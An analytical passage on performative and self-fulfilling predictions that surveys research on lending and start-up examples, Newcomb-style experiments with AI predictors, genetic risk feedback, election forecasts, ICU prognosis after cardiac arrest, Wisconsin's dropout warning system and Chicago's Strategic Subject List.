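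Stability extends the idea of a self-consistent forecast to whole models. Retraining a stable model on the data it has produced gives the same model, but retraining leads to a stable model only under certain conditions.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and their example can be adapted to lending. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have steady incomes and half have irregular ones. If the lender gave everyone a score of 50%, then 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would repay. Scores affect interest rates, so each percentage point that a score is above 50% raises the applicant's chance of repaying by a fifth of a point, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount. The lender can choose how far apart to set the two groups' scores.

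| Model | Scores for the two groups | True chances of repaying | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original data | 70% and 30% | 74% and 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The model trained on the original data understates the gap it creates. The stable model is exactly right about both groups. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between them, but the larger gap in interest rates makes repayment easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. It achieves the lowest error by making applicants with irregular incomes less likely to repay than under either of the other models.

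Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models must be close together when predictions have little influence and the measure of error is well behaved. In the lending example, the gap between the two can be large when scores strongly affect repayment, but it disappears as that effect shrinks to zero.

A stable model is also much easier to recognise than an optimal one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can test for stability with data from a single deployment, by checking whether another model would have fitted those data better. To test for optimality, they would have to know what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because people in an echo chamber hear nothing that challenges what they already believe.

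### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate learning from steering with a simple identity. Suppose model φ is in use now and the institution considers replacing it with θ. The error of the new model after deployment is

Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))].

The first term is the new model's error on today's data, and reducing it is called learning. The term in brackets is the change in error caused by changing the data, and making it negative is called steering.

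In the earlier start-up example, the current forecast is 0.5, with an expected error of 0.25. If the forecaster switches to 1, the error doubles to 0.5 on today's data, in which half of such start-ups fail. But publishing the new forecast raises the survival rate to 80%, which lowers the error by 0.3, to 0.2. All the improvement comes from steering, since the forecaster has learned nothing about start-ups and describes them less accurately than before.

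The usual test of a new model on old data would catch this case, because it measures only the first term. But it would miss any steering the model does after deployment. How much an institution can steer people depends on its power over those it scores. A small lender whose customers can easily go elsewhere can steer them less than a lender with no competitors can.

Steering can also be helpful, as when schools identify students who may not graduate and support them. It is a problem in the start-up and lending examples because the aim is predictability, which may have nothing to do with what the people affected want. The theory allows for other aims. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* mentions measures of success that directly reward a desired outcome, so a school could judge a model by how many students graduate.

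### Calibrated but uninformative forecasts

The same paper, by Juan Carlos Perdomo, returns to Morgenstern's question and gives a stronger positive answer than the one from 1954. Perdomo proves that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however outcomes react to them. The reaction need not be continuous or known to the forecaster. But the proof assumes that predictions affect only outcomes, not the characteristics the model uses, and that outcomes stay within known limits.

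The algorithm bases each new forecast on its past errors, giving more weight to errors from similar people and similar forecasts. If outcomes in comparable cases have been higher than predicted even for the highest possible forecast, it predicts 1. If they have been lower than predicted even for the lowest, it predicts 0. Otherwise it searches for a forecast at which the weighted errors cancel out. After many rounds, the forecaster keeps every prediction rule used so far and picks one at random for each new person. The remaining calibration error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

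Randomizing the forecast solves the problem of jumps. In Perdomo's example, an event's true probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no fixed forecast is correct. But if a forecaster switches at random between 50% and a number very slightly above it, the event happens about half the time, which matches the average forecast.

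This largely answers Palacio-Vera's complaint about how much a forecaster needs to know, at least for predictions that an institution makes repeatedly. A lender or a school district can learn from thousands of cases. The method helps much less in forecasting whether a particular bank will fail this week, because there is no long series of similar forecasts to learn from.

Calibration alone does not make the forecasts useful. In the same example, the calibrated forecaster always publishes a number close to 50%, and the event happens about half the time. These forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Their expected squared error is about 0.25, which is no better than for a coin toss and is essentially the highest of any available forecast. If the forecaster published 0 every time, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the error would be 0.01. Publishing 1 every time would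 make it happen 99% of the time, with the same small error.

Perdomo concludes that a good predictor needs to steer outcomes as well as match them. That follows if accuracy is the goal, as it is in the paper's comparison. But the forecaster who publishes 0 is accurate because the forecast itself made an uncertain outcome nearly certain, not because the forecaster discovered something the calibrated forecaster missed. The error is 0.01 whether the forecaster publishes 0 or 1, but if the event is a student's graduation, the choice matters a great deal.

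### What accuracy after deployment can show

If a model's predictions stay calibrated after deployment, people can rely on them for planning as long as the model and the way people respond to it stay the same. For example, when a model predicts that similar start-ups each have a 50% chance of surviving, and half of them do survive, those odds are accurate and useful to an investor, whatever caused them.

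A forecast's accuracy cannot show whether the forecast helped cause the outcome. Suppose that start-ups in one town have a 50% chance of surviving regardless of the published forecast, while in another town their chance is 0.2 + 0.6*p*, where *p* is the published probability of survival. If forecasters in both towns always publish 50%, their records will look equally accurate however long they continue. But a more optimistic forecast would raise the survival rate only in the second town.

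If a model always gives the same score to people with the same characteristics, its records cannot in general separate the effect of the score from the effect of the characteristics, as Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) show in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, because no two people in it have the same characteristics and different scores. The problem may become visible only when the institution changes its model. In the simple case they analyse, the extra error from relying on the old data grows with the square of the predictions' influence and with the average squared difference between the old and new models' scores.

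Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which a prediction's effect on the outcome can be measured. In the first, the scores contain some randomness, so similar people get different predictions by chance. In the second, the model gives only a few possible outputs, such as "high risk" and "low risk", so applicants just on either side of the cut-off are nearly alike but receive different labels. In the third, the model is much more complicated than the direct relationship between people's characteristics and their outcomes, so the prediction's effect can be separated from that of the characteristics. All three require the institution to record its predictions. A lender that keeps only its applicants' characteristics and repayment histories lacks the information it needs to find out whether its scores made people default.

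## When people learn what has been predicted about them

A prediction about a person can change what they do as soon as they hear of it, before any lender, employer or platform acts on it. They may follow the prediction, ignore it or deliberately act against it. Naito and Shirado studied these reactions by turning Newcomb's problem, an old puzzle about prediction and choice, into a game for small sums of money.

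### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. It has the same rules as the two-box experiment described earlier, but instead of $1 and $3, there is $1,000 in a transparent box and $1,000,000 in an opaque one. The million is there only if the predictor expected you to leave the $1,000. In the version given in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), the predictor has made thousands of these predictions and has always been right.

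Causal reasoning favours taking both boxes, because nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box, and taking both gives you $1,000 more whether it is full or empty. Evidential reasoning favours taking only the opaque box, because your choice is a sign of what the predictor foresaw. If you take only that box, you will almost certainly find $1 million in it, and if you take both, you will almost certainly leave with $1,000. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) recounts that people divide almost evenly on the problem, and that many on each side think the other half is just being silly.

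*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) points out that the predictor in the puzzle cannot see the future directly. It does not have to be perfect either. If it is right with probability *p* whichever choice you make, evidential reasoning gives the opaque box alone an expected value of 1,000,000*p* and the two boxes together 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*). The opaque box alone is worth more when *p* > 0.5005, so this reasoning favors taking only that box even if the predictor is just slightly better than a coin toss.

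### Leaving a dollar behind

Naito and Shirado ran four preregistered studies with 1,305 participants in total. In the first, described earlier, 41% of the AI group left the dollar, compared with 26% of the random-wheel group.

The gap was wider in the second study, which had 601 new participants. Only 15.3% left the dollar when the second box depended on a random generator, but 45% did when it supposedly depended on an AI's prediction. Another group first chatted with a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which asked about an expensive purchase and their attitude to luck. It had instructions to end by describing their personality and telling them it knew what they would do next. The chat had no detectable effect, and 42% of that group left the dollar. Hearing that an AI had made a prediction seems to have been enough to change people's choices.

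Across both studies, about 43% of participants left the dollar in the AI groups and 18% in the random groups. Mentioning an AI multiplied the odds of leaving the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

Naito and Shirado report that this reduced earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%. Both figures describe the same loss of 43 cents per person, as a share of the $4 available if the second box was full or the $1 available if it was empty. But that loss is relative to what participants would have earned if everyone had taken both boxes. Some people in the random groups also left the dollar, and compared with those groups, the mention of an AI cost participants about 25 cents each.

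The third study used imaginary situations instead of money. In one, you have already interviewed at a company that makes offers only to candidates it predicts will not interview elsewhere. A second company then invites you to an interview. You don't know the first company's decision, but it is final, so turning down the invitation cannot help you. The other situations involved a mobile data coupon and paid tasks on a freelancing platform. Across all three, 10.6% of participants gave up the extra opportunity when the story contained no prediction, 26.7% did so when an AI had made one, and 36.6% did so when a human expert had. The tendency is therefore not specific to AI, and human experts may influence people more.

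### Did people treat their choice as evidence?

Naito and Shirado think the AI led more people to use evidential reasoning. One way to test this is to calculate how accurate an evidential reasoner would need to think the AI was. If the reasoner thinks the AI is right with probability *p*, taking only the second box is worth 3*p* and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − *p*), so leaving the dollar makes sense only if *p* is above two-thirds.

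In the second study, participants in the AI groups estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, the second box alone is worth $1.86 on average and both boxes together are worth $2.14, so someone with average beliefs should have taken both under either kind of reasoning. Some participants presumably believed the AI was more accurate, but those who left the dollar did not clearly rate its accuracy higher than those who took it did.

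Naito and Shirado respond that a person must not only believe in the predictor but also expect to act as they had anticipated. Someone can think the AI has correctly read their intentions and still treat the final choice as independent of its prediction. A statistical model that mixed causal and evidential reasoning fit the choices best, though only slightly better than a purely evidential one. In the mixed model, the estimated weight on evidential reasoning was 0.68 in the AI groups and 0.44 in the random groups, with an 83% probability that it was higher in the AI groups. The researchers acknowledge that this is not decisive. Because each person chose only once, the researchers also had to estimate the weights for whole groups, using the same choices the weights were meant to explain.

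The participants' explanations suggest that they chose only the second box for different reasons. One used evidential reasoning, writing that if the AI was highly accurate, the only way to get the most money was to commit to the second box. Others said they had expected the AI to think them cautious, so they did the opposite. This was a poor plan, because if the AI did expect them to take both boxes, the second box was empty and they got nothing. These participants count toward the 43% even though they were trying to defy the prediction.

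Others seem to have believed they could still affect the result. In the freelancing story, one participant wrote that the AI would screen them out if they applied for both tasks, although the platform had already made its decision. This is ordinary causal reasoning, based on a misunderstanding of the situation or perhaps on a reasonable suspicion that companies reverse their decisions.

The difference between the AI and random groups is good evidence that belief in a predictor affects choices, because chance determined which group each person joined. Why it affects them is much less certain. Ignorance of AI doesn't seem to be the reason, since people with higher AI literacy were more likely to leave the dollar. People who liked taking risks were also more likely to leave it, while beliefs about free will and determinism made no detectable difference.

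### Five rounds with the same predictor

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. For about half of them, the AI always predicted they would leave the dollar, so the second box was always full. For the rest, it always predicted they would take both boxes, so the second box was always empty.

When the box was always full, about half of people left the dollar throughout. When it was always empty, the share fell to 30.6% by the last round. This raised the AI's overall accuracy from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado say this pattern is consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

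A simpler explanation is that the participants learned the payoffs. Someone whose second box is always empty gets $1 for taking both boxes and nothing for leaving the dollar, so they would soon learn to take both even if nobody had mentioned a prediction. If the predictions themselves had influenced people, the other group should have become more likely to leave the dollar, and they did not.

The prediction still helped to make itself come true, because it determined what was in the box. This is the kind of self-fulfilling prediction that Biggs describes as working through a person's circumstances, so its success is weak evidence that people came to see themselves as the AI described them. Their average estimate of the AI's accuracy also stayed at about 58%.

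More puzzlingly, 30.6% of the group with the empty box still left the dollar in the last round, twice the share in the second study's random groups. Naito and Shirado conclude that an AI's predictions can influence people even after repeated failures. They may be right, but the comparison is between people's fifth choice in one study and other people's only choice in another. A better control group would find the second box empty in every round without hearing anything about an AI.

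### What people do with a genetic risk score

A genetic test tells people that they have a high or low risk of a condition, whereas participants in the two-box game never saw a prediction before they chose. To separate the effect of the news from the effect of the genes, Turnwald and colleagues (2019), in *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk*, tested volunteers' genes but then assigned them results at random. People's bodies responded in line with the results they received, for instance in how their heart and lungs worked during exercise, and in some cases the news had a larger effect than the gene.

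This is strong evidence for a self-fulfilling prediction, because a different result would have led to a different outcome. But the effect may not extend to other conditions. *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses to acute stress* (Vogel, Barthel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 76 participants. Some heard that they had a high genetic risk of being very sensitive to stress, others that their risk was low, and a third group that they had a low risk for stress but a high one for diabetes. Everyone then gave a speech in a mock job interview and counted backwards from 2,043 in steps of 17 in front of two unresponsive judges.

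The participants with the bad news about stress were more concerned about their results than the other groups. They were also more restless than the low-risk group just after hearing the news, and more restless than the diabetes group just after the interview. Their blood pressure, heart rate and levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose no more than anyone else's. The study could have missed small effects, and the deception only partly worked, since people with the high-risk result rated their belief in it 3 out of 5 on average. Even so, the study suggests that a prediction can change how people feel without changing how their bodies respond.

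Learning a true result can also affect how people perform. Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew they carried a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease did worse on memory tests than carriers who did not know.

Long-term habits seem much harder to change. A 2016 review, *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, combined six studies of physical activity with 1,704 participants. The difference in activity between people who received a genetic risk estimate and those who did not was 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most of those studies relied on self-reported exercise, but *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk*, a trial with 569 middle-aged adults in England, measured activity objectively and found a similar result. Eight weeks after receiving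 lifestyle advice, people who had also received a genetic estimate of their diabetes risk were no more active than those who had received only the advice.

This null result may disappoint doctors, but it is also evidence against the fear that people will give up once they learn their risk is high. *Genetic Pathways Underlying Individual Differences in Regular Physical Activity* draws this conclusion from the same kind of result. If bad news made people fatalistic, we would expect them to have exercised less.

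The evidence on diet is more mixed. *The effect of communicating the genetic risk of cardiometabolic disorders on motivation* describes a web-based trial with 1,269 healthy Europeans in which genetic information led to a slightly better diet. It also describes other studies that found no lasting change. *Diet and exercise changes following direct-to-consumer personal genomic testing* found that customers of a genetic testing company who had more high-risk results ate slightly less fruit afterwards. Those whose sense of their own risk had risen most also did slightly less vigorous exercise. These associations are consistent with fatalism, but they were very small, and the customers were not randomly assigned their results.

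Timing may partly explain the difference between the laboratory and everyday life. In the experiments with false results, people did the test soon after hearing those results. A person deciding whether to go for a run two months after hearing a result may hardly be thinking about it.

### Election forecasts and the decision to vote

An election forecast can affect whether people think their vote matters, even though it does not predict what any one voter will do. Herbert Simon had considered voters who switch to the predicted winner or loser. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) studied people who might not vote at all.

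In their first experiment, 4,151 Americans read a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Some read that their preferred candidate would get 55% of the vote, and others read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning, based on the same polls. The probability made a close race look like an easy win. People who read it expected the candidate to get 64.6% of the vote, while those who read the vote share expected 56.5%.

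Part of the reason was confusion, as nearly one in ten of those who saw only a probability gave roughly that number as the candidate's share of the vote. But when the forecast gave the candidate an 87% chance of winning, people put the chance at only 70% on average, whereas the third step of Nowotny's argument might suggest that they would treat a likely win as a certain one.

The forecasts had little effect on whether people said they would vote. About 93% said they would in every condition, and the researchers describe the slight drop after more extreme forecasts as an exploratory finding. Saying you will vote costs nothing, so they designed a second experiment in which voting cost money.

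In one voting game, 1,171 people joined one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote for their own. Each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, they saw a randomly chosen forecast of their team's share of the vote and its chance of winning. Compared with even odds, a forecast chance of winning 20 percentage points higher or lower reduced voting by 3.4 points, and one 40 points higher or lower reduced it by 6.9 points. The forecast share of the vote had no detectable effect.

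Since winning instead of losing was worth $4, paying $1 to vote made financial sense only if the chance of casting the deciding vote was above 25%. The size of the group did not change how players responded to the forecast, which suggests they did not make that calculation. Westwood and colleagues think people make a rougher judgment about whether their vote could plausibly matter.

In the game, voting fell about equally whether a team was likely to win or lose. If the same happened in an election, turnout would be lower but the predicted winner would usually still win. The forecast could make itself wrong if it mainly kept the leading candidate's supporters at home. Westwood and colleagues suggest that such an effect may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016, because the websites that published these forecasts had mostly left-leaning audiences.

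The researchers did not measure how forecasts affect turnout in a real election. In American surveys, people who expected one candidate to win easily were about 2.5% less likely to vote, but they may have differed from other voters in other ways. The researchers also cite French overseas territories, where turnout fell by 12 percentage points when people voted after exit polls had been released. That is better evidence that people stay at home when they think an election is over, but an exit poll is much more conclusive than a forecast made weeks earlier.

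### Defying a prediction

Someone who knows a prediction about their choice can, in principle, prove it wrong by choosing something else. Psychologists use the term reactance for the unpleasant feeling that someone is threatening your freedom. It can lead you to reassert that freedom by doing the opposite of what they want or expect.

*Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024) describes a 1975 experiment by Hannah and colleagues. Participants took a personality test and, after hearing that it could predict their choices, chose between pairs of card designs. They defied the predictions more often when they believed them moderately or highly accurate than when they believed them inaccurate. This is the opposite of what one would expect if people simply deferred to a good predictor. But the predictions were fake, and participants received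 the same payment whatever they chose.

Gorny and colleagues tested real predictions by asking 754 people in the US and UK how much of £2 they would give to a stranger. A model trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used details such as age, education and religion to predict whether each person would give at most a quarter, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. Before deciding, some participants saw their prediction, which stated flatly how much they would give.

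The researchers expected people to move away from the predictions, but found no clear evidence of this overall. People who saw a prediction gave less, 31.5% of the money on average compared with 35.8% in the control group. Most of this difference fell within the predicted ranges, so it did not make the predictions fail.

The content of the predictions also may not have caused the change. In another version, a human expert decided whether participants would see the model's output. Some participants were told that the expert had found the tool unhelpful and withheld their prediction. They gave only about 29%, even though they had no prediction to defy, and may have been reacting to the expert's decision.

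People who scored above average on a questionnaire measuring reactance showed signs of defiance. Seeing a prediction moved their gifts about 3.8 percentage points further below the predicted range. This comparison was exploratory. They could also have defied many of the predictions by giving more, so the fact that they gave less suggests that defiance is easier when it saves money.

The model was right about 62% of the time, and participants heard that this was 85% better than a random guess. But always predicting the middle range would have been more accurate, because about 70% of the earlier decisions fell there. People might react differently to a system that had been right about them many times before.

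### When people conform, ignore or resist

A prediction seems most likely to be self-fulfilling when people don't have to decide to go along with it. Participants who got false genetic results did not choose how their lungs would work, and those in the stress experiment probably did not choose to feel restless. Changing a diet or exercise routine takes repeated decisions over months, and people who receive a risk score usually keep their old habits.

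People are more likely to resist a prediction when it concerns a free choice, they dislike having their freedom limited, and defiance has little downside. Choosing the other card design is an easy way to show independence. Few people would try to develop diabetes to disprove a low risk score, and those with a high score can prove it wrong simply because they want to avoid the disease, without any reactance.

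People also have a reason to conform when they think someone will reward them for being predictable. In the two-box game and the job interview story, participants gave up something of value because they thought the predictor would favour people who did so. This could not help them, because the decision was already final. But a real employer or lender may keep collecting data and revise its prediction. Behaving like the kind of person it prefers can then be sensible, even for someone who doubts the prediction.

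## When institutions act on predictions about individuals

An institution can act on a prediction without telling the person it is about. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department estimated how likely each public middle school pupil was to graduate from high school on time. Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) describes the lists schools received, which marked each name green for low risk, yellow for moderate risk or red for high risk. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a "Predicted" Life* (2023), a former pupil recalls that many students were surprised to learn this was happening in their state.

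Institutions usually act on a score when it crosses a threshold. This is like the builder's rule for covering a roof, except that the institution sets the threshold and the result affects someone else. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the model gives people who have had a stem-cell transplant less than a 10% chance, they don't get a treatment that might have saved them, and more of them may die. If ECMO later improves enough to help these patients, doctors may not notice, because no patients in this group receive it.

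The same kind of score can also prevent what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* contrasts two hospital models. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, and staff use it to arrange follow-up care that keeps those patients well. The other predicts death, and a high score may lead doctors to stop treatment. In these cases, whether a prediction is self-defeating or self-fulfilling depends on what the hospital does with it.

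### How a harmful model can look more accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients while its measured accuracy improves. Its main example is an imaginary cancer centre that gives all its patients radiotherapy to relieve symptoms. The numbers below are added for illustration.

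Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive for six months. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive that long. The centre wants to spare some patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it builds a model from its records. The model correctly predicts survival chances of 60% and 40% for the two groups. Doctors then give radiotherapy only to patients with a predicted chance above 50%, because they think the side effects are easier to justify for people who will live longer.

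But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, and survival in the fast-growing group falls from 40% to 25% without it. The centre is now treating only the patients who do not benefit. Overall survival falls from 50% to 42.5%. That is 15 more deaths among every 200 patients.

The centre might check the model by its AUC ("area under the curve"), a common measure of how well a model ranks people. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who survived a higher chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

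Van Amsterdam and colleagues show in an appendix that, with only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who were in the high-scoring group and the share of deaths that were in the low-scoring group. Before the change, 60 of every 100 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60 of every 100 deaths were among patients with fast-growing ones, so the AUC was 0.60. Afterwards, the shares were 60 of 85 survivors and 75 of 115 deaths, so the AUC was about 0.68.

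| Policy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy for everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| No radiotherapy for fast-growing tumours | 60% | 25% | 42.5% | 0.68 |
| Radiotherapy for everyone, plus a new drug for fast-growing tumours | 60% | 50% | 55% | 0.55 |

In the last row, the centre uses the same scores to decide who gets an extra drug, which raises survival in the fast-growing group to 50%. This brings the two groups' survival rates closer together, so the model ranks patients less well. A manager who looked only at the AUC would keep the policy that kills patients instead of this one.

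In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that this can happen without unusually strong treatment effects, and that the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse. Their proof assumes two groups of patients, doctors who previously treated everyone or no one, and a patient mix that stays the same, and few hospitals meet those conditions. The result therefore shows that AUC alone is not enough to judge a policy, but it doesn't show how many models in use are harmful.

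### Why a model that stays calibrated changed nothing

Checking calibration would have exposed the problem at the cancer centre. The model predicted a 40% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but after the change only 25% survived.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result. If a model is calibrated on the old records and is still calibrated once doctors use it to choose treatments, using it has not changed anyone's chance of the predicted outcome. Calibration in both periods means that each group's score equals its survival rate under the old treatment policy and also under the new one. The two rates must then be equal, so either the group's treatment stayed the same or changing it had no effect on survival.

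They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which is slightly too strong. If the centre had stopped treating the slow-growing tumours instead, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40% and the model would have remained calibrated, but half the patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them. The proof also relies on each group having its own score. When many different patients share a score, a new policy could help some and harm others without changing their average outcome.

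This is compatible with Perdomo's proof that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions, because that proof requires calibration only after deployment. The cancer centre could achieve that calibration by lowering the second group's score to 25%, but doctors would still be withholding a treatment that works.

### Was the prediction wrong, or did the action fail?

Three findings are easy to confuse: that a prediction was wrong, that the action based on it failed, and that the prediction caused its own outcome.

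Suppose doctors give each of 100 patients a 90% chance of dying, withdraw life support from all of them, and all 100 die. If 90 would have died anyway, the prediction was right and acting on it caused 10 deaths. If only 60 would have died anyway, the prediction was badly wrong and acting on it caused 40 deaths. The hospital's records would be the same in both cases, so no one could detect the mistake from them.

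Suppose a school arranges tutoring for 100 pupils who each have a predicted 30% chance of dropping out, and 30 drop out. The prediction may have been right and the tutoring useless. Or 40 may have dropped out without tutoring, in which case the prediction was too optimistic and the tutoring worked. It's also possible that the pupils received little tutoring. As *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out, predicting a student's results does not improve them unless someone acts on the prediction.

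Researchers can tell whether a prediction was wrong only if they know what happens to people when nobody acts on it. They can tell whether an intervention worked only by comparing people with similar scores who did and did not receive it. To show that a prediction fulfilled itself, they must show that a different prediction would have led to a different outcome, which is Biggs's condition.

### Life support after cardiac arrest

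Some of the most worrying evidence concerns predictions by doctors rather than AI. Many people remain in a coma after their hearts are restarted, and doctors use reflexes, brain scans and other tests to estimate whether they will recover. If the outlook is poor, doctors and families may decide to withdraw life support. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* analysed hospital records in which almost all deaths from brain injury followed such a decision. Doctors therefore rarely find out whether a patient given a poor prognosis would have recovered.

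Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how often patients die who might have recovered with continued treatment. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre, 1,431 died without it being clear whether they could have recovered. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, possibly after less intensive care than they might have had. Small groups from a pool of 38 international experts reviewed each case and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

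At least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more in 64% of these cases, but all of them did so in only 16%. At least one expert put it at 10% or more in 14% of cases, but all of them did so for just 18 patients. The median estimate was below 1%. Most of these patients would probably have died anyway, but a small chance of recovery across hundreds of people can still mean some avoidable deaths.

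These are opinions about what would have happened, and nobody can check them. The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw life support. They did recognise 30 patients who had recovered, whose cases the researchers had mixed in with the others. But without better evidence, the range of possible answers is very wide. Counting every uncertain death as a possible recovery would raise the share of good outcomes from 26% to 86%.

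The timing of decisions is another concern. Among patients who recovered, a quarter took more than 91 hours to wake up, while half of the withdrawals of life support for a poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours. Doctors seem to wait longer when patients are formally assessed. Lagebrant's *Feasibility study of predicting functional outcome after cardiac arrest* analysed a large international trial in which doctors withdrew life support from about 36% of patients, whether or not they had received the trial's formal assessment. The median time to withdrawal was 141 hours with the assessment and 53 hours without it. However, the two groups differed in other ways, and more of the early withdrawals were for reasons unrelated to the brain.

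The best way to test a poor prognosis is to keep treating the patient. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) came close to this. They followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 could walk and look after themselves or needed only some help.

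A single test could be seriously misleading. Of 29 patients with good outcomes whose eye reflexes were tested in the first week, five had shown no reflexes. But no patient with two or more bad results within 14 days had a good outcome. In the study, doctors had withdrawn life support early from 39 other patients, whose test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who went on to do poorly.

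This is good evidence against the view that the standard tests seem accurate only because doctors act on them. But the sample is small, and finding no errors among at most 33 patients who recovered is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%. The evidence also doesn't cover patients who lose life support in the first three days, as nearly half of Elmer and colleagues' withdrawal group did. A bad prognosis seems to be mostly right when it is based on several tests and given after a long enough wait. The danger of a self-fulfilling prognosis is greatest when doctors decide early.

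*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes self-fulfilling prognoses that change whether a patient survives from those that change only how death comes about, as when a patient who would have died next week dies today. In either case, doctors lose the chance to learn from the case. A machine learning model trained on the same records would treat both kinds of death as evidence that the prognosis was hopeless. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, though this leaves developers with less data on the patients they need to know about.

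### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

A school that receives a dropout warning is supposed to help the pupil graduate, which would make the prediction wrong. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used data on more than 200,000 pupils to test whether Wisconsin's warning system helped pupils graduate.

The system used over 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, family income, race and details of the school, to estimate their probability of graduating on time. Pupils with an estimate below about 75.5% got a high-risk label. Those just above that line got a moderate-risk label, so the researchers could measure the label's effect by comparing pupils on either side of the line.

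Pupils just inside the high-risk group were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time than those just outside it. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the label may have had no effect. If the estimate is right, the benefit was large, about equal to the gap in graduation rates between schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles.

This is some evidence against the fear that a high-risk label makes pupils fail. The students writing in The Markup worried that it would discourage struggling pupils, but the data make a large effect of that kind unlikely among pupils near the cut-off. However, many pupils did not know about the system, so the comparison mainly tests how schools used the labels and cannot show how pupils would have reacted to hearing them.

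It is hard to say why the effect wasn't clearer. The department recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department did not specify how schools should help these pupils, and nobody systematically recorded what help they received. The help may have been ineffective, or the pupils may have received very little. An earlier randomized trial of similar systems in 73 schools, which Perdomo and colleagues cite, found a small fall in chronic absence after a year and no effect on the other outcomes measured, such as suspensions and low grades.

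The scores also underestimated White pupils' chances of graduating more than other pupils'. Among pupils whose actual chance was 80%, White pupils had a score of around 35% and the others around 60%. Schools that worked up from the lowest score would therefore have reached White pupils before equally at-risk pupils of other races. White pupils could still have received the high-risk label less often, as students complained in The Markup, because a smaller share of them were at risk in the first place. The study could not establish whether the system widened the gap in graduation rates.

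### Police lists of people

Schools and hospitals at least intend to help the people they score. Police use their lists both to help people and to surveil them, and their own actions produce some of the outcomes used to judge the lists.

In 2013 the Chicago police began piloting the Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their estimated risk of being involved in a shooting. It named individuals, unlike forecasts of crime by place. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the pilot in *Predictions put into practice* (2016), comparing people on the list with similar people not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

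If the police were trying to protect people on the list, they failed. Officers had received little guidance on how to use the names, and the researchers suspected that officers had treated them as leads in shooting investigations. The extra arrests may have been of guilty people the police would otherwise have missed, or of people suspected because they were on the list. Either way, the list would look more accurate when judged by arrests than if the police had ignored it. Chicago stopped using it in 2019.

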